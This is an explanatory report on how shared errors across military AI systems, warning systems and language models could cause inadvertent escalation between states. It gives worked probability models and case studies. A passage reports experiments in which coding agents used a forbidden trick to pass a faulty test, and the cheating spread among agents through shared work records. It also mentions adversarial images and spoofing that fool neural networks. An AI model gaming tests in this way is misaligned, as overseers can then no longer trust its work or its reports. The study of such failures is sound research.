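# Shared machine errors and inadvertent escalation between states: assessing and reducing the risk

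## How a machine's mistake could widen a conflict

Armed forces use computer programs to watch for attacks, pick out targets and advise commanders. Many units often run the same program, so a single flaw can mislead all of them at once. If that happens while two states are in a crisis, one side may open fire or raise its alert level because of an attack that never took place, and the other side then has to respond to real fire or a real alert. Judging this risk takes some knowledge of how machines fail and how rival states interpret each other's actions.

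Copies of the same program can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose one hundred human sentries stand along a disputed border, and low sun on a window looks to each of them like a muzzle flash. One is tired and fires, while others hesitate, call the next post, or remember the window from that morning's walk. If one hundred copies of one program stood guard instead, with the same cameras and settings, a glint that fooled one copy would fool every copy that received the same picture. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each sentry, human or machine, wrongly fires at one in a hundred such sights, and that the humans err independently. Both groups would then average one wrong shot per sighting. The humans' errors would be scattered single shots, which a rival might attribute to nerves. The programs would all hold fire ninety-nine times in a hundred, but the other time all hundred would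 fire together, which would look very much like an ordered attack.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may not recognise the same thresholds. In 1995 NATO planners fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation of the war.

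In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, follow the usual division into three kinds:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state means to widen the conflict, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state's intended action crosses a threshold of its rival that it did not expect to cross. The NATO missiles are a small example. A large one is the United Nations advance into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war after Western leaders had considered that possibility and dismissed it.
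- **Accidental escalation:** the conflict widens because of a mistaken or unauthorised action. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

The idea of inadvertent escalation owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. As RAND summarises it, he worried that NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and ballistic missile submarines for ordinary military reasons. This would cripple Moscow's early warning and shrink its means of nuclear retaliation, and Moscow might then use nuclear weapons while it still could. No malfunction is needed for this to happen, and *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) presents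 the danger as one that naturally accompanies conventional war.

A machine's error can lead to accidental or inadvertent escalation, depending on whether the machine itself acts on the error or only gives people false information. If a weapon mistakes a friendly or neutral aircraft for an incoming missile and shoots it down, it has carried out an attack that nobody intended, and any escalation that results is accidental. A warning program might instead wrongly report that a rival is preparing to strike, leading the government to disperse its missile launchers as a precaution. If the rival reads this as preparation for a first strike and the conflict widens, the escalation is inadvertent, because the government chose to disperse the launchers but did not expect that reaction.

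These categories overlap. A government that fully believes a false alarm might launch a pre-emptive attack, which would be deliberate escalation on a false premise. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, makes much the same point about false alarms and adds that one crisis can involve several of these mechanisms in turn. He also adopts Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive step makes another less secure; the fog of war, meaning confusion about what is happening; and offensive military doctrine. A shared machine error would do most of its harm through the fog of war. If five command posts report the same false threat because of the same error, a commander may mistake the reports for five independent confirmations.

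Assessors need to distinguish between kinds of escalation because the remedies differ. RAND's researchers point out that threats cannot deter inadvertent escalation, since nobody has chosen to escalate, so each side has to learn where the other's thresholds lie. For accidents, they recommend reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and training. They also warn that measures meant to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

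There is a serious case that the danger is small. In an October 2024 essay on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), Lin-Greenberg argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is good evidence that a single stray shot is unlikely to drag two unwilling governments into war. It is weaker evidence against the danger of false alarms, because leaders who respond to one do authorise what follows but are wrong about the facts. The argument also concerns how wars begin, and a war already under way can widen with much less deliberation. And because people did nearly all the watching and firing in the cases on record, those cases are a limited guide to the effects of machine errors.

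### What the machine does, and who can stop it

Some weapons select and attack targets themselves, so a mistaken attack by one is already a use of force. Warning systems detect and report launches or approaching aircraft, so their errors do harm only if someone acts on them. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned.

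The last type is the decision-support system, which advises commanders or writes intelligence for them. SIPRI divides these systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data into a picture of the situation, predictive systems forecast events, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Even a descriptive system can push its user towards an escalatory conclusion through what it displays and how it words it. SIPRI is most concerned about predictions of intentions. A program may calculate accurately where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines its path, but still do badly at inferring from troop movements whether a government means to attack. A decision-support system can also spread an error without a fleet of weapons, because one program that serves a hundred headquarters can mislead the staff at all of them.

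How far any of these errors travels depends partly on human control. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, separates three degrees of it:

| Degree of control | What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets and mortar rounds. The system tracks and aims; an operator checks that the target is real and the sky clear of friendly aircraft, then authorises fire. |
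| Human on the loop | Can halt a system that is already acting | The Patriot air-defence battery in its auto-fire mode, which engages threats unless the crew intervenes. |
| Human out of the loop | Can do neither in time | Harpy, a munition that circles for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area for radars and dives into one it finds. |

The label describes how a force uses a weapon as much as the weapon itself. Patriot crews can also run their batteries in a mode that requires approval for each shot. A stop button does not guarantee control. Scharre compares it with the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed, where a driver who is not paying attention has only the illusion of being in charge. He also acknowledges that a person in the loop may learn of a failure only after the first wrong shot, though that person can usually prevent a second.

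That protection weakens when every operator relies on the same faulty display. A hundred people may then each approve a wrong shot. The underlying habit is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. SIPRI expects this bias to grow worse as systems become harder to interpret.

In a crisis, a fully autonomous weapon could also start fighting without a human deciding to, even if it identifies its target correctly. A commander who launches a Harpy has already decided to use force, because the munition does not come back. A reusable armed drone, however, could patrol a tense border for days. Scharre notes that such a drone might attack a legitimate enemy target when nobody wanted an attack.

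### The argument about copies

Scharre's 2016 report contains the standard statement of why shared errors deserve separate treatment. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Complex weapons will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. A flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon.
3. Many weapons may therefore fail at the same time.
4. Each failing weapon can go on doing damage until a person intervenes or its ammunition runs out.
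5. People in the same position would be most unlikely to make the same mistake all together.

Conclusion: a force of autonomous weapons could do catastrophic harm by mistake, even if each weapon errs less often than one under human control.

Scharre bases premise 1 on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and one failure quickly sets off the next, accidents, however rare, become inevitable over a long enough period. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Most are presumably harmless, but nobody can test every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

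Premise 2 is almost self-evident for exact copies of a program. It applies less well to weapons that differ in their sensors, software versions or suppliers, and an assessor will encounter many of these.

Premise 5 matters more to the argument than its place in the list suggests. Scharre writes that "humans tend to be idiosyncratic" and thinks this diversity makes them naturally resilient to mass failure. That is plausible, but he cites no study for it at that point, and soldiers share training, orders, rumours and fears. If people also tend to make the same mistakes together, machines may still be worse, but by less than the argument implies.

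Scharre reaches this conclusion even though he assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and accepts that it may fail less often than one under human control. He is concerned about how failures cluster, so a low average error rate, the figure a manufacturer is most likely to offer, does little to address his concern.

### Same error, same time, high speed

The argument combines three claims that can be true or false separately: the machines make the same error, they make it at the same time, and they act on it faster than people can respond.

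Evidence that machines share an error comes from examining what they have in common and from giving them identical inputs to see whether they fail on the same ones. Brand names are not enough to show whether the machines' errors are shared or independent.

A shared flaw may have no effect for years, so an assessor also needs to know what would trigger it and how many machines the trigger would reach at the same time. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the aircraft were nearly lost. Every aircraft had the same flaw, and all eight crossed the line together. If one had flown the route a week earlier, its crew could have warned the others, and the flaw would have been far less dangerous even though it was just as common. An assessor has to look for evidence on timing in deployment plans,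 software update schedules and network links, because a laboratory test of a single machine will not show it.

**High speed.** The machines' speed matters relative to how long people take to notice a failure, understand it and stop it. Only timed trials with real crews can establish how the two compare. If a hundred programs raise the same false alarm at once but wait a day for someone to review it, the errors are probably harmless. A single fast weapon can do great damage even without copies that share its error. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before someone corrects it.

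When both sides automate, their systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre calls this hypothetical exchange a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused on stock markets. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too quickly, but he notes that battlefields have no such mechanism. The analogy illustrates the danger, but it is not evidence that armed forces have connected their weapons in a way that would allow such an exchange. An assessor would need to examine the actual systems on both sides to establish that.

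An assessment can then take its questions in this order:

1. What could this system do or report by mistake, and which of the rival's thresholds might that cross?
2. What does it share with other systems, including those that are supposed to check it?
3. How many of them could one event mislead at once, and how likely is that?
4. How often would people doing the same job make the same mistake together?
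5. In past failures and near-misses, what stopped the error, and would it still be there to stop this one?
6. What would the rival see, and how quickly would it respond?
7. Could a person recognise the error and halt the system before that response came?
8. Which changes to the design, to doctrine or to agreements with the rival would break the chain, and what new risks would they bring?

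## Finding the causes of error that machines share

Two machines from different makers can still fail together if both rely on the same map file, training pictures or radio signal. An assessor who compares only the finished machines will probably miss the shared source, which may be several steps back in the chain of causes. A better method is to pick one dangerous error and trace everything that could cause it.

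### Working back from one error

In a hypothetical example, a coastal command uses three systems, each built by a different company, to confirm an air attack. A radar program classifies aircraft, a patrol drone identifies them by camera, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) merges the two reports into a summary for the duty officer. The error that matters is a false report of approaching bombers.

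1. List every unit that could make the error or pass it on, including any that check the others. Here that means all three.
2. Write down what each unit depends on, then follow each item back to its supplier and to that supplier's own sources. The radar program and the drone turn out to look up aircraft sizes and speeds in the same commercial database.
3. Mark anything that appears under more than one unit. The database goes on this list. The language model never opens it, but any mistake in it reaches the summary through the other two reports.
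4. For each marked item, describe an event that would set off the error, and count the units that would meet this event before a person could step in. Suppose the database lacks a new type of airliner, whose size and speed match a bomber better than anything else in it. Both systems would get the airliner wrong on its first flight along the coast.
5. Give all the units the same inputs and compare their wrong answers. Suppliers may not know where their own data came from, so the paper trail will have gaps.
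6. Ask who could bring about the event on purpose.

The duty officer in this example would see three reports of bombers, all of them due to one missing entry.

Step 2 is the laborious one. These are the items to look for:

| What the units share | An event that could set off the error in many at once |
|---|---|
| Code | A date, position or workload that nobody tested, which all the units meet together |
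| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | A picture, sound or phrase that the model misreads, put in front of every copy |
| Training data | The first appearance in the field of something missing from the data |
| Instructions and settings | One badly worded order or badly chosen alarm threshold, sent to every unit |
| Sensors | Glare, cloud, dust or jamming over the area that they all watch |
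| Navigation signals | The loss of a satellite signal, or a false one, wherever the transmitter reaches |
| Databases | A wrong or outdated entry that many units look up in the same hours |
| Suppliers | A faulty component, or a break-in, at a company that serves several makers |
| Update channels | A bad update that reaches every connected unit within minutes |
| Agents that copy one another | One agent's error, once it enters a record that the others read |

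These causes differ in reach. A false navigation signal affects only receivers within range of the transmitter, while an update can affect units on every front.

Models can easily share gaps in their training data, and these gaps are hard to see. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when several models learn from one set of data. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up a fraction p of the cases the models will meet, and the data consist of n examples drawn at random. The chance that the data contain no such case is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one aircraft in a thousand is of the rare kind (again an invented figure), a set of 1,000 examples will contain none about 37% of the time, and a set of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. All the models may well then fail on the rare kind together, because they had no examples of it to learn from.

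Other errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers that a model starts from, and may disappear when the model is retrained. The supplier can therefore retrain the model several times on the same data, and an error that appears in every run probably comes from the data. A second model trained on the same data would then be a poor check on the first. However, the formula is too optimistic about a rival's secret aircraft, because no collection of old pictures, however large, will contain it.

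### Two failures that struck many machines at once

Accounts of the F-22 failure at the international date line differ on how many aircraft failed and why. Scharre, relying on what a retired general told CNN, writes that eight jets lost all their computers. FlightGlobal reported at the time that twelve jets had set out from Hawaii for Japan and turned back. An Air Force spokesman said that six of the twelve had malfunctioned, according to Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*.

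Officials told Time that problems with the satellite positioning and communications links began about a third of the way into the flight. According to Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007), the pilots restarted their systems without success and followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Time attributes the failure to the date line, which the jets' 1.7 million lines of code did not account for. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* instead attributes it to the jump in longitude there, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east. The date line is a plausible trigger, but the Air Force confirmed neither explanation. Its own news story, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only a software issue affecting navigation.

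By the spokesman's account, six of the twelve jets did not malfunction, though all twelve presumably ran much the same software. Those six may not yet have reached the trigger when the squadron turned round. The number of identical units sets an upper limit on how many will fail together, but the true number may be well below it. Engineers therefore estimate a beta factor, the share of failures whose cause disables all similar units together, instead of assuming that every failure is of that kind.

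Restarting did not help, probably because it put the same software back into the same conditions. The jets got home because the tankers could still navigate. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a fix within 48 hours, and the Air Force applied it to all 87 of its F-22s.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is far better documented. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends its security software, Falcon, small files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature added in February 2024, whose definition listed 21 inputs while the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every file accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July a new file required a particular value there. The program tried to read an entry beyond the end of its list, and Windows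 crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services, and the outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, as did Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes.

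CrowdStrike ran automated tests, but all of them accepted any value for the twenty-first input, just as the earlier files had. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new file and passed it, because it too was written on the assumption that the code would supply 21 inputs. An assessor who counted the tests and the validator as two safeguards would have been wrong, since neither could have caught this flaw. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines first.

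Correcting the file stopped further downloads, but it did not repair machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike did not report until 29 July that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. The problem is worse for weapons, because nobody can correct a missile 78 minutes after launch.

In both cases the machines stopped working, but neither failure produced a false target or a mistaken shot. The failures are therefore better evidence that many machines can fail together than that many will attack together. A mass shutdown could still be dangerous in a crisis, because a commander whose screens all go dark may well suspect that the rival switched them off. CrowdStrike said that the outage was not a cyberattack, but the same assurance would carry less weight from a rival government.

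### When an adversary chooses the moment

Both of these failures were accidental and happened to occur in peacetime. In a conflict, someone will be looking for ways to trigger such failures. Scharre lists three: hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and what he calls behavioural hacking, which exploits a machine's predictable behaviour to manipulate it.

All three are more rewarding when the target has many copies. An adversary who buys or captures one drone can study it in private for months, and whatever works on that drone should work on the others of its type. Scharre describes two hackers who announced in 2015 that they could take over the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. He also cites research on neural networks, programs that learn to recognise pictures from examples. The researchers produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but the networks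 identified them as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A similar pattern painted on a roof might fool every drone that flew over it. This is an extrapolation from laboratory images, and changes in angle and light would make the drones harder to fool.

Attackers have already exploited a shared supplier. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares the CrowdStrike outage with the SolarWinds attack of 2019. Many federal agencies managed their networks with a SolarWinds program called Orion, and the attackers got into several of those networks through Orion instead of attacking each agency directly. CrowdStrike's mistake reached its customers in much the same way, through software that they trusted and had installed themselves.

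For faults that someone could set off on purpose, the past failure rate is of little use in judging the chance of a trigger. It is better to ask what an attack would cost and how many units it would reach. A natural fault that occurs once in ten years will probably occur on a quiet day, but an adversary who has found the same fault can wait to trigger it until both sides' forces are on alert. The adversary may also misjudge the effect. A false signal meant to send a fleet of drones off course could take them across a border instead, which the other state would see as an incursion.

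### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A command that worries about shared errors might buy its language models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt that this would make the models' errors much more independent. They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. Agreement on right answers is not a sign of a shared flaw, so they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

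When both models in a pair were wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question there has three wrong answers, so random choice would have given one third. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten choices, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Anyone reviewing only the suppliers would have judged that pair independent, because the similarity appeared only when both models were given the same questions.

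Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were about 7 and 5 points. Armed forces that each pick the best model on the market may therefore choose models that make the same errors. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A second model used to check the first could miss errors for the same reason.

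Forecasting is closer than answering exam questions to the predictions of intentions that worry SIPRI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

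The measure inflates that contrast. Every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so surprising events push all the errors the same way. If half the events happen, two forecasters who never consult each other and answer every question with a random number between 40% and 60% will have errors that correlate at about 0.99. Spiro took the human range from earlier research and did not calculate it for individual forecasters on these 568 questions, so the gap between people and models could be much smaller than it appears.

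Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader form of this objection to the leaderboard studies. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper with Kim. Models may agree on wrong answers simply because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards, estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer choice, and looked for agreement beyond what these estimates would predict. Most of the correlations shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

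The lack of correlation does not show that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues ran the analysis on OpenAI's models alone, which very likely share designs and data, the correlation vanished there too. With no other models for comparison, the method treats any mistake that they all make as a sign of a difficult question. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models came back. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. They cannot say which reading of the Helm data is correct.

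For someone assessing a weapon or a warning system, the dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. If five models misread the same radar track because the track is hard to read, the commander still receives five wrong reports. A sixth model would help little, but a better sensor might help more. To find out whether people would read the track any better, the assessor would have to test people on it too. Different models, like separately written software, may not fail independently, so an assessor should measure whether they do on the task at hand. None of these studies used military data or tested the models in a simulated crisis.

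### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also share an error by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write code that would pass a set of tests. One test wrongly rejected correct code, so an agent could pass it only by using a trick that its instructions forbade.

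When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Shared instructions could also lead agents to cheat. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single sentence told them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

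Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, which was not marked as accepted or rejected, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share of cheaters to 12%.

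Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It is unclear how far the habit carries over to new work. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a fresh problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

The rates may not transfer to military agents, because every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating earned the agents a passing mark, whereas a false sighting of a missile launcher earns no such reward. But military agents that share a list of targets would also read one another's entries, as the agents in the experiments did, and some of those entries would be marked as confirmed. If one agent repeated a false entry, the next agent to read the list would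 find two. Tests of single agents would not show this. An assessor should run the agents as a group, plant one false report and count how many agents repeat it.

### Could rival states share the same errors?

Most of the answer is inference, because the three companies in Spiro's study are all American and none of the studies above compared two rivals' military systems. Still, the same error could end up in both rivals' systems in three ways.

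One source of shared errors is common training data. Developers in rival states can collect the same public web pages, and Spiro suggests that overlapping training data is one reason the three models' errors matched, but did not test this. A second source is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. If two armed forces adapted the same one, they would probably keep many of its errors. Kim and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of them apparently built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The third source is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Since those outputs include wrong answers, the new model is likely to learn some of them, although nobody knows how many would remain after further training.

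All this is more plausible for language models that advise staff than for radar or sonar programs, because armed forces presumably train those programs on their own secret recordings.

For a shared weakness to mislead both sides at once, something would also have to trigger it in both systems. Rivals watch different things through different sensors, so their systems will seldom receive the same input. Public events are the most likely exception. After an unexplained explosion on a border, or a convincing faked video, each side's model might classify the event as an attack by the other. A shared tendency could do harm even without a single trigger. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of events happening, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If the models advising both sides overestimated the chance of an attack in the same way, each government would see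 the other prepare for one. But the study's questions covered many subjects, and the same bias may not hold for war.

A state cannot inspect its rival's systems, but it can run its own test cases through the open-weight models that the rival's developers would most likely start from. If those models make the same mistakes as the state's own systems, the rival's systems may make them too, and the state's planners should stop assuming that the other side will see the situation correctly.

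## Calculating how often many machines will fail together

An assessor who knows what a group of machines has in common can estimate how often they will fail together, starting with the case where their errors are independent. Two errors are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. If two machines each err independently in 1% of situations, both will err in one situation in 10,000.

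Correlation measures how far real errors depart from this. For two units with the same error rate p, the correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) is:

ρ = (chance that both err − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

The correlation ρ between two units' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the units always err together. If each unit errs with probability p, then once one has erred, the chance that the other errs in the same situation is p + ρ(1 − p). When errors are rare, even a small correlation raises this chance a good deal. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.1, the chance is 10.9%, nearly eleven times the usual rate.

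### One hundred units, one error on average

Suppose each of the 100 border sentries in the earlier example, human or machine, has a 1% chance of wrongly opening fire in a given situation. (These numbers and those in the worked examples below are invented.) The sentries will average one error per situation no matter how much they have in common. What they share changes only how the errors are grouped across situations.

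If the errors are independent, the chance that no unit errs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The chance of exactly k errors is the number of ways to choose k units from 100, multiplied by 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. Adding this up from k = 10 to k = 100 gives the chance of 10 or more errors, which is about 8 in 100 million.

If the error is fully shared, the units all fire or all hold fire, so the chance of at least one error and the chance of ten or more are both 1%.

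Shared errors therefore make incidents rarer but larger, and whether that is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If each wrong shot does the same harm, the average harm is the same for shared and independent errors. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong shots, so that ten shots do a hundred times the harm of one, the average harm is about 2 for independent errors and 100 for shared ones, taking the harm of one shot as 1. But if a single wrong shot is enough to start a war, the chance of war is 63% with independent errors and 1% with shared ones.

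A rival might also ignore a few stray shots and respond only when the number fired at once reaches some threshold. If the threshold is four, independent errors are still the greater danger, with a 1.8% chance of provoking a response against 1% for a fully shared error. If it is five, the shared error is the greater danger, because independent units produce five or more errors only 0.34% of the time. At ten, the shared error is more than 100,000 times as likely to provoke a response. An assessor therefore needs some idea of the rival's threshold before judging shared errors to be worse.

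### Votes and the beta factor

Shared errors also do more harm where a force relies on its machines to check one another. Suppose a force has three warning systems and raises an alarm only if at least two of them signal one. Each system gives a false alarm in 1% of situations. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two give a false alarm in the same situation is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is about 34 times lower than the chance for one system alone.

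Reactor engineers, who depend on spare pumps and duplicate controllers, have a simple way to correct this figure. They divide the chance Q that a component fails into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β, the beta factor, is the share of failures in which all similar components fail together. The remaining failures are independent. The current handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), notes that the model ignores cases in which more than one component fails but not the whole group.

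If a tenth of the false alarms are shared, β is 0.1. All three systems then err together in 0.1% of situations, and each errs separately in another 0.9%. Voting does not filter out the shared errors. Two or more of the separate errors coincide in about 0.024% of situations, so the vote gives a false alarm in about 0.12% of situations, four times the rate if all errors were independent.

Adding more systems and taking a majority does little to help:

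| Systems voting | No failures shared | A tenth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

The vote can never fail less often than βQ, because every system added to the group has the shared fault too. Reducing β helps more than adding systems. Three systems with a β of 0.05 fail in about 0.08% of situations, which is better than any number of systems with a β of 0.1. Stricter voting rules have the same limit. A rule that all three systems must agree before an alarm goes out would fail in one in a million situations if their errors were independent, but in about one in a thousand with a β of 0.1.

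For software, β may be very high. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for a reactor's automatic shutdown system. Eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, judge from sensor readings whether to shut the reactor down. The paper estimated that 4.5% of hardware failures would disable all eight processors, compared with 43% of software failures. Another 57% of software failures would disable the two processors that read the same division's sensors, and in about 0.3% a processor would fail alone.

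The researchers based these figures on judgement rather than measurement, scoring the system on eight points, including the diversity of its software and the similarity of its inputs. They had adjusted the scale so that identical software could score close to 1, and they note that the result matches their assumptions. The assumption is reasonable, since identical programs normally give identical outputs when they receive identical inputs.

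Separately written programs should fail together less often, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured by how much. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which programs written by people had failed together. AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 69 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and 48 versions passed a first screen. On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, when about 115 times would be expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points, when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

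Voting still helped: single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and majority votes of three failed on 131. One very bad program exaggerates this improvement, since it failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged fewer than one failed vote per million. Still, 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs. An assessor who finds that a supplier's programs share faults should expect much less benefit from voting than the supplier calculated, but should not dismiss it.

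### How many independent units is a group worth?

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent units would be as informative as the correlated group. If n units have the same error rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the effective number is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. The average of n independent yes-or-no answers, each "yes" with probability p, has a variance (a measure of its spread) of p(1 − p) ÷ n. If every two answers have a correlation of ρ, each pair adds a term, and together these terms multiply the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent answers whose average would have the same variance.

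With ρ = 0.1, 100 units count as 100 ÷ 10.9, or about nine, independent units. A thousand would count as 9.9, and no number could count as more than 1 ÷ ρ, which is ten. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the same limit by writing the variance of the average as the sum of (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ n, which shrinks as units are added, and ρσ², which stays the same (σ² is the variance of a single unit). They asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented market scenarios and examined the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. Averaging over more models, however many, could have removed only about half of that variance.

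Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models that agreed would almost certainly be right. People disagreed on many of the questions, so the correlation may be lower on clearer ones.

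The formula can also show how little a second opinion adds when models' errors are correlated. Spiro's three forecasting models had an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes them equivalent to 1.2 independent models. Spiro calls them "a single oracle with noise", although this way of measuring the correlation overstates it. Adding weaker models can even make a group less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

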